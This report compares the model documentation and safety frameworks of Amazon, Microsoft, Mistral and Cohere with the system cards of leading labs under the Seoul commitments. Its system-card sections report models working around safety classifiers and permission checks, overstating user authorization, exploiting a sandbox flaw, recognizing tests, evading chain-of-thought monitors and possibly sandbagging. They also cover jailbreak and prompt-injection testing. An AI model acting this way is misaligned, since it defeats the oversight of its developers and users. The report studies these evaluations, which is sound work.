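# Model documentation from Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere compared with that of the leading AI labs

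## What did Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere promise to publish in Seoul?

AI companies usually publish documentation when they release a new model. At a minimum, it describes what the model can do and how it scored on standard tests. Fuller documents also cover safety, including how the developer tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable public models, publish these safety documents with their main releases, often at great length. Other developers' practices vary much more.

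Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere made the same promise about documentation as the leading AI labs. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit on AI in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement with sixteen companies. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the four companies alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other nine signatories were Meta, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI from the United States, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later. All twenty agreed to the same text, regardless of how capable their models were.

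### Why these four

Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all train general-purpose language models and sell them to other businesses. They are "second tier" because their own models are a step behind the leaders', not because of their size. Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, and both do a lot of business renting the leaders' models to cloud customers, including Anthropic's Claude at Amazon and OpenAI's GPT models at Microsoft. The models they build themselves, such as Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's Phi and MAI, have not had the same standing.

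Mistral, from France, and Cohere, from Canada, are far smaller than Amazon and Microsoft and depend mainly on their own models for income. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, calls Mistral the top European AI company, so a company in the second tier worldwide can still be first in its region. "Second tier" is a rough label with no official ranking behind it, but it is useful for identifying companies that took on the leaders' obligations without having comparable models.

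Microsoft and Amazon had published outlines of their safety policies before the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies that did so, and Cohere and Mistral are not among them. The Seoul announcement includes statements from executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, but none from Mistral. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage the risks of frontier models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke of safety frameworks and the need to keep adapting them. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wanted effort to go to the risks most likely to cause problems, and named disinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as the most pressing concerns. These differ from the severe risks that the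 commitments are about.

### Four kinds of document

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model, its intended uses, its test scores and its limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper presented in 2019.

A *technical report* is a longer paper in which a developer explains how it built a model and how well the model performs. Not all technical reports cover safety tests. University departments and corporate laboratories were publishing such papers themselves, without waiting for journal review, long before the AI industry existed.

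A *system card* is a developer's report on the safety testing of a model and its safeguards, usually published the day the model is released. OpenAI used the term in 2022 for its image generator DALL-E 2 and popularized it in March 2023 with the system card for GPT-4.

A *safety framework* sets out a company's policy rather than describing a particular model. It states which severe risks the company tests for, what results would count as too dangerous, and what the company would then do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared that September.

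Companies and journalists use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. Fortune (2025) treated them as two names for the same safety report, and Google typically puts its safety information in what it calls a model card. A document's title is therefore weak evidence of its contents.

### What the companies agreed to publish

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is about 900 words long. It has an opening passage, a list of good practices and eight numbered clauses. Each of the three parts includes a promise to publish something.

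The firmest promise is in the opening passage, where each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. This is the only item with a deadline. If a company later changes its approach, it is supposed to explain the change and its reasons publicly.

Clauses I to IV describe what the company must work out, and so roughly what belongs in the framework. Under clause I, it assesses the risks of its models, including before deployment. Under clause II, it sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It must give specific examples, explain how it chose the thresholds, assess whether a model has crossed one, and monitor how close the model is to doing so. Clause III covers the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds. Clause IV covers what happens if those safeguards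 fail, up to a commitment not to develop or deploy the model.

In the list of good practices, alongside items on cybersecurity and labelling AI-generated images, the companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This is the item closest to a promise of a document for each model, and it covers nearly the same topics as a model card. It does not mention dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with severe harm such as a weapons programme or a major cyberattack. A company that posts benchmark scores, warns that its model makes mistakes and names some prohibited uses can reasonably claim to have kept this promise.

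In July 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and five other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that were more demanding on this point. The wording about capabilities, limitations and uses was almost identical to that of the Seoul text, but the companies also promised to publish a report for every significant new model release, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. The Seoul text doesn't include a promise to publish these reports.

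Clauses VII and VIII are about transparency. In clause VII, the companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of clauses I to VI. In clause VIII, they promise to explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing their models and frameworks. Clause VIII includes the words "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

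The commitments do not mention a "system card" or "model card", and they set no format, length or due date for documents about individual models. Clauses II and VII together can reasonably be read as something like a duty to publish a system card, and they are probably the best argument in the text for a safety report with each release. A company has to check its frontier models against its thresholds and be open about how it carries out its checks, so the public ought to learn what the checks showed for a given model. But a company could also publish a careful framework, describe its testing process once in general terms, call that transparency on implementation, and then say very little about the next model it releases.

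### The exceptions

Clause VII lets a company withhold information whose publication would increase risk, such as a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens. The company may also withhold sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted this limit on the transparency promise at the time. The text names nobody to judge what is disproportionate, so in practice the company decides. Some of the withheld detail should still go to "trusted actors", a term that includes the company's home government, but the public cannot see whether it does.

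For second-tier developers, the definition of "frontier AI" may matter more than either carve-out. The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, that covers little besides the leaders' newest models. A developer whose model trailed them by half a year would not have to document it under the agreement. The two governments probably did not intend so narrow a reading, since several of the sixteen companies they recruited had no model that would have qualified. Still, any company could adopt the literal reading, and it would benefit Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere far more than OpenAI.

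The wording of the Seoul commitments has left room for dispute even over a leading lab's conduct. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics told Fortune that this broke both the White House pledge and the promise made at the Seoul summit. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling the commitments. The letter also called on Google to set a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models, since the Seoul text contains none. Nobody in that dispute doubted that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model, but a smaller signatory could first contest whether its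 own model was one.

No regulator enforces these commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the announcement but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

### Who published a framework, and when

The French summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and three of the four companies published a framework around that time. METR keeps a public register of such documents, and the March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework to 8 February 2025. Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February. The exact date of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is less clear. Its file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like two draft dates from early February, and METR included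 it, along with the other two, in a comparison of twelve frameworks in March 2025.

Mistral missed the deadline. In a press release of 19 February 2025, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, listed Mistral among the companies that had fallen short, though it found the same of most signatories, including Meta and xAI (The Midas Project, 2025). When METR updated its comparison in December 2025, Mistral was still not among the twelve companies with a published framework. An undated copy of METR's register, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral among the signatories without a published framework, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

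Some frameworks are also more complete than others. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, including Amazon's and Microsoft's but not Cohere's. These thresholds are the element that corresponds most directly to clause II.

Some companies have revised their frameworks often. A later copy of METR's register, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3 in May 2026 and then 3.4. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, but a month later the revision was not yet in the register.

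Amazon and Microsoft used their frameworks to address documentation of individual models, which the Seoul text had left open. Amazon commits to publishing information about its safety and security evaluations in connection with the launch of each frontier model. It suggests "model service cards" as one place for this information but doesn't specify how much it will publish. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) provides for documentation that summarises evaluation results, the deeper assessment of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards. Microsoft includes this among examples of safety measures it uses, so the commitment is weaker than Amazon's, which is tied to each launch. However, readers can check a Microsoft model's documentation against the framework's list of contents.

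## What does a leading developer's system card contain?

Anthropic released its new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with a system card on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The system cards for their previous models date from the first week of September and have mostly the same parts, so the examples below come from all four cards.

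Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), explains that Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

### How the developer made the model

A system card usually begins with a summary of the findings, followed by a short account of training. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this account takes less than a page. Anthropic says it used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also names its web crawler, says the crawler follows website owners' instructions about which pages to leave alone, and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026.

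OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is vaguer. It mentions "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information, and describes in general terms how OpenAI trains models to reason before they answer.

Neither account includes a figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Several laws use that number to define which models they cover. The leaders disclose least in this part of the card, presumably because competitors would read it most closely.

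### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Both companies test whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Some tests are sets of questions or computer tasks that software can grade, and others involve people.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of people work with the model's help on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results from the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that someone without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos.

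These numbers are rough. An uplift study compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model, but here the graders and participants were guessing how people would do without it. Among the model's limits, Anthropic reported that no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and that Mythos tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by the threshold they inform, and adds some exploratory ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. Given a hypothesis and some context, the model estimated the probability that the experiment would support the hypothesis. Because the results were private, the model should not have been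 able to recall them from its training data.

Scores like these do not settle whether a model is too dangerous to release, so the developer compares them with the thresholds in its safety framework and states a conclusion, called a threshold finding here. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also rated Astra, but not Sol, High for AI self-improvement. It had first reached a Critical finding in September, for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explained that a Critical rating for cybersecurity means a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

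Anthropic defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

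The weak point of a system card is the step from test scores to a finding. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about CB-2 but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have triggered it. The developer keeps a lot of discretion. In the September card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people rather than real ones. Those are decent reasons, but readers can weigh them only because Anthropic published where the score fell as well as its explanation.

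Findings also give critics specific claims to dispute. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

### Safeguards against misuse

A model may be able to help with something harmful but still refuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Developers test these safeguards through red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers from the model.

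OpenAI's September card describes two kinds of test for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other AI models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so GPT-6 Astra could not simply have learned to resist its methods. In the other test, the attacker converses with the model and changes tactics as it goes. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attempts, so the test gets harder as OpenAI allows more attempts. OpenAI ran both tests with its production classifiers switched off, so the results reflect the model's own refusals and probably understate the protection users get in practice.

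In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and obey them. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

### The model's own conduct

Besides misuse, both companies test for alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends when nobody is trying to misuse it. These tests have become a very large part of the cards. According to its table of contents, the Fable 5.1 card's longest chapter is the one on alignment, at 49 pages.

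Much of the evidence comes from observing the model at work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

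Tests for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, affect how to interpret every other result in a card. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that this should worry people, because equal scores are weaker evidence of equal behavior if the newer model recognizes more of the tests.

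### Outside testers

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic acknowledges this in the September card and says outside evaluators tested several versions of the model, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. OpenAI's September card has separate sections on findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

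Some testers publish their own accounts, which can show how much time and access they had. An unusually precise example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested versions with all safeguards on, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early version of Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, against 21.6% for human experts. That score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

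In the same exercise, SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the early version of Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would probably not have reached ordinary users. SecureBio still thought the fix was important, because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers and developers switch them off for trusted customers.

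### Length, order and timing

The leading labs don't share a template. Anthropic's cards are as long as books. Its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, as Willison (2026) noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The 5.1 card had over 200, including 27 on the model's possible welfare and 40 on ordinary performance tests. In documents this long, customers can easily miss disclosures that might matter to them. Willison was passing on another reader's discovery, deep in the June card, that Anthropic had made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models.

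OpenAI changed the order of its system cards between September and November. The chapter on severe risks starts on page 71 of the GPT-6 Astra card, after health, hallucinations and alignment, while the biology tests start on page 7 of the GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI also revises its cards after release and logs the changes publicly. In the four weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it corrected a set of health scores from a misconfigured test, expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, and added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

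The best-known late model card is Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in mid-April 2025, about three weeks after the model. It was six pages long, and critics found it thin. Google said the March version was an experimental release. But the public was already using the model, and any risks it posed did not depend on the label. If "experimental" releases don't need a safety report, a company can postpone the report for as long as it keeps the label.

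### Eight questions for any model's documentation

Comparing a 319-page card with a six-page one by length would reveal little about their substance, so this report uses the eight questions below. They cover timing and topics from the severe-risk parts of the leaders' cards, and they apply equally to documents called model cards or technical reports. The questions measure disclosure, so a company could do well on all eight and still release a dangerous model, though outsiders would be more likely to notice.

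1. *Was the document out by release day?* Customers decide whether to adopt a model, and attackers begin probing it, as soon as it is available. Timing matters most for open weights, where the developer lets anyone download the model's parameters and cannot take them back. Release day here means the first day the public can use the model, even if the company calls it a preview.

2. *Does it describe training data and training compute?* Data affects what a model knows about dangerous subjects, and whether it had already seen the answers to its tests. Compute helps outsiders judge which laws apply. It would also help them assess a claim that a model is too weak to count as "frontier" under the Seoul commitments.

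3. *Does it give dangerous-capability results with numbers?* A bare statement that testing found no serious risk leaves outsiders with nothing to check. With numbers, they can also follow a trend, such as the rise from 8.4 to 15 working days in Anthropic's biology exercise.

4. *Does it state a threshold finding?* A finding commits the company to an interpretation of its own scores, and under most safety frameworks it determines which safeguards the company must apply. "The model has not crossed the threshold" counts as a finding. Silence does not.

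5. *Does it test the safeguards against misuse?* Two models with the same knowledge of pathogens pose very different risks if one refuses dangerous requests and the other can be talked round in a few minutes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get round a model's refusals that succeed.

6. *Does it assess the model's own conduct, such as deception or awareness of being tested?* Businesses now give models access to their files and software, where a model that hides mistakes or exceeds its permissions can do damage without any attacker. Evaluation awareness also affects how far readers should trust the other results.

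7. *Does it name outside testers and their access?* A company has a commercial interest in passing its own tests. Names let readers look up the testers and their reports. Access matters because a tester who sees only the finished product, with every safeguard on, cannot measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

8. *Does it report failures?* Every model has some. A document with only good results is closer to marketing, and readers have less reason to believe the good results in it. To count, a failure has to be specific. A general warning that the model can make mistakes is not enough.

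Some answers will be "partly". The table applies the questions to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's documentation is a demanding standard for the other companies. Anthropic also publishes system cards for cheaper models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Out by release day? | Almost certainly | The launch was on 9 November, and Mowshowitz published a detailed review of the card on 11 November |
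| Training data and compute? | Partly | Mowshowitz found no meaningful change from earlier cards, in which Anthropic described its data in general terms and gave no compute figure in the training section |
| Dangerous-capability numbers? | Yes | Among others, the 15 working days and the 13 of 16 participants in the biology exercise |
| Threshold finding? | Yes | Not at CB-2, and not over the disputed threshold for autonomous AI research |
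| Safeguards tested? | Yes | Separate sections on harmful requests, malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection |
| Model's own conduct? | Yes | Sections on honesty, sandbox escapes and the model's awareness of graders |
| Outside testers and access? | Yes for names, less clear for access | METR and the UK AI Security Institute each have a section |
| Failures reported? | Yes | Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the biology exercise, and the teams' operational problems with its products |

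## What has Amazon published about Nova and Ergo?

Amazon announced its first Nova models in December 2024, about six months after the Seoul summit, and described them in a paper it labelled both a technical report and a model card. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025) introduces three models that produce text (Pro, Lite and Micro), an image generator called Canvas and a video generator called Reel. The 2025 date refers to a copy the team posted for researchers that March.

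Amazon's later reports refer to this paper for their approach to safety. The company organizes the work around eight dimensions of "responsible AI", including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. For red teaming, Amazon's staff attack the model, software generates further attacks, and outside firms cover subjects that need specialists. In December 2024, Amazon had not yet published a standard for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release.

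### One threshold for each risk

Amazon set that standard two months later in its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The framework covers three kinds of severe risk and defines one "critical capability threshold" for each:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.* A model crosses the threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what public research and tools already allow.
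- *Offensive cyber operations.* A model crosses the threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- *Automated AI research.* A model crosses the threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

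These thresholds are high. A model could give an attacker a lot of help and still fall short of "reliably", and it could do most of a research team's work and still fall short of "fully". OpenAI and Anthropic each define two levels for biological and chemical weapons, so their findings can show a model getting closer to the worst case, whereas Amazon can only report whether a model is below its threshold.

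Amazon also promised two separate rounds of testing before it deploys a frontier model. A "maximal capability evaluation" determines the most the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections around it are good enough. Separating them matters because a filter can hide a dangerous ability without removing it. The methods are benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies, and a footnote describes the uplift studies as controlled trials.

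If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report this to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders decide whether to release it. Amazon promised to publish safety information "in connection with" each frontier launch, but did not say how soon after a launch it must do so.

### Nova Premier's launch report

Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025 with a short technical report. In it, Amazon (2025) stated that Premier was below all three thresholds and named the benchmarks behind each finding, but left out the scores.

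Amazon gave more detail about who had done the red teaming. The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for ways a user might get round a refusal by calling a chemical by another name. The research firm Nemesys Insights explored threats to nuclear facilities, including insider sabotage, cyberattacks that release radiation and plutonium theft. Deloitte tested scientific knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Amazon published no results from any of this work, so readers could not check its three reassuring findings at launch.

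### The July evaluation of Premier

Amazon published the scores in July, two to three months after the release. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) called their paper the first "system-card-style disclosure" of how Premier measured against the thresholds. They all worked for Amazon, so the comparison with the leading labs' format is the company's own.

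They began with benchmarks, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge with four options per question. Premier answered 84% of its 1,273 biology questions and 66% of its 408 chemistry questions correctly, two or three percentage points better than Nova Pro. Its lead was larger on tests of laboratory procedure. In ProtocolQA, the model must correct an error planted in a lab protocol in each of 108 questions, and Premier scored 48% compared with Pro's 34%. On BioLP-Bench, which requires written answers about mistakes in 11 real protocols, Premier scored 23% and Pro about 10%.

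Nemesys then selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts scored each answer without seeing one another's scores. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer, which Amazon reports as a 61% failure rate. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for danger on scales of 0 to 10.

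From this, Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely displayed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. This is much more worrying than the April launch report, in which Amazon described "consistent rejection of unsafe or ambiguous prompts". The two statements may be based on different kinds of prompt, since Nemesys chose questions that would indicate uplift rather than crude requests for a weapon. Even so, a customer who read only the launch report would have had the wrong idea of how Premier handled hard questions about biology.

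The evidence for the finding on weapons is thin. In April Amazon had mentioned uplift studies with Nemesys, but in the exercise described in July, nobody attempted a task with or without the model. The exercise covered only biology, and Krishna and colleagues called it limited and exploratory. The model's answers were accurate but incomplete, so "below the threshold" seems a fair reading. However, experts reached that judgement by assessing the text, while the threshold concerns what a non-expert could do with it.

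#### Cyberattacks

To test Premier's ability to help with cyberattacks, Amazon used quizzes on security knowledge and Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes data to recover a hidden string. Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the quizzes but solved no more of the puzzles.

Amazon's account of six attempts shows why this result is hard to interpret. Premier solved one easy puzzle outright. In another, it had outlined an attack when content filters cut it off. In the other four, it described a workable approach but stopped before finishing, which Krishna and colleagues attribute largely to safety training rather than to a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the score understates what Premier can do, which is what the threshold is about. But the score is accurate if Premier was unable to finish. Running the tests with the filters off, on a version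 trained not to refuse, would have helped to tell these explanations apart, as a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to do.

Amazon's security staff tried to get Premier to write malware that security software would miss, and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They judged Premier to be below the threshold, and Amazon's published reason is that the model or its filters blocked the work. Amazon did not say how many attempts they made or how many succeeded, and it named no outside tester for this risk.

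#### AI research

The finding on AI research is much better supported. Amazon ran Premier on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks designed by METR. In one task, the AI agent must repair a deliberately damaged part of a language model. Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, then submitted a repair that didn't run. In another, it rebuilt a model using only a short list of permitted operations, but the result performed no better than the model it had started from.

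METR reviewed the full transcripts of six tasks and rescored the work by hand. Every solution either failed to run or performed materially worse than a reference solution. METR found no sign of hidden ability and thought better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change the conclusion. A model at this level is far from able to replace a team of researchers.

The same chapter describes the closest thing in Amazon's documents to a test of a model's own conduct. In 100 simulated research projects, several copies of the model worked together or competed while another AI invented difficult situations for them. A panel of AI judges looked for unsafe tool use, attempts to get round safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules.

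| Share flagged for review | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agents | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Whole scenarios | 33% | 56% |

Amazon's explanation is that a more capable model behaves in more complex ways, which gives the judges more to flag. That may be part of it, but the company gave no examples, so readers can't tell whether the flagged agents were breaking rules or only doing something unusual. Amazon reported that none of the behavior crossed a threshold, but this isn't very informative because none of the three thresholds concerns misbehavior by the model itself.

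METR read logs from these simulations too and saw no precursors of sabotage or deception. However, it noted that Amazon's filters had been on throughout and recommended repeating some of the tests with the filters off, in case they had masked deliberate underperformance. To its credit, Amazon published this advice.

### What Amazon published with Nova 2

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary report dated 31 October, cites the Premier evaluation as an example of how the company shares the results of risk assessments.

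About a month later Amazon launched Nova 2, a family of four models called Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic. As in April, Amazon named its benchmarks in the technical report and stated that the models were below all three thresholds, but gave no scores for dangerous capabilities. It worded its claims a little more cautiously than it had for Premier, calling its assessments "current" and saying that those on weapons were continuing.

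Amazon listed more outside firms. Besides Nemesys and METR, it named ActiveFence and Innodata for red teaming, and Chatterbox Labs, EnkryptAI and Gray Swan among those that tested the guardrails. It also mentioned D-REX, a benchmark it had helped build for detecting deceptive reasoning. The chapter has no results from any of them. Its only table of figures shows how well Nova 2 models classify unsafe content written by others, which Amazon concedes is "not directly related to model safety".

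Amazon also gave customers a service card, the format that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses to describe its AI products. The card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, is useful to a business deciding whether to buy the model. It warns against relying on the model for professional advice in medicine, law or finance, and discloses that the safety guardrails are meant for only 15 of the more than 200 languages the model supports. When a customer switches on extended reasoning, the model's chain of thought is hidden, and AWS advises customers who need to audit that reasoning to consider this limitation carefully.

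According to the card, Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as self-harm and animal abuse. The figure was over 95% for 8,500 toxic prompts and 95.8% for 1,400 prompts inviting biased answers. The datasets belong to Amazon, so outsiders can't judge how hard they are. AWS gave no comparable rate for weapons or hacking, and no results for attackers who keep changing their approach.

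The card has two sentences on weapons. AWS wrote that it saw "no indications" that Nova 2 Lite increased access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. The card describes the release as of 2 December 2025.

### The January evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite

The full evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks later. It again uses the phrase "system-card-style disclosure" and finds the model below all three thresholds. Its main benchmark results are below, with those of two earlier models.

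| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 82% | 84% | About 82% |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Errors in lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Written answers on lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology troubleshooting (Virology Capabilities Test) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking puzzles without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
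| Hacking puzzles with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The test in the virology row asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it, even with internet access. Amazon mentioned that average to show how hard the test is but didn't point out that Nova 2.0 Lite and Nova Premier both beat it. The July evaluation left this test out, so readers didn't learn that Premier outscored the experts until about nine months after its release.

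A model that beats virologists on a written test may still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill. But the benchmarks can't rule out that kind of help, so Amazon's case depends heavily on the uplift study.

Amazon also tested whether the model could recognize 105 chemicals from images of their structures, answer questions about the safe ones and refuse questions about the dangerous ones. Its accuracy was between those of the two older models, and Amazon judged it more cautious than Premier about dangerous chemicals.

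#### The study with nearly 800 people

For Nova 2.0 Lite, Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants, a much more extensive test than the earlier scoring of 120 prompts. Nemesys concluded that the model was below the overall threshold for weapons, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. In response, Amazon expanded its filters and added monitoring on related topics.

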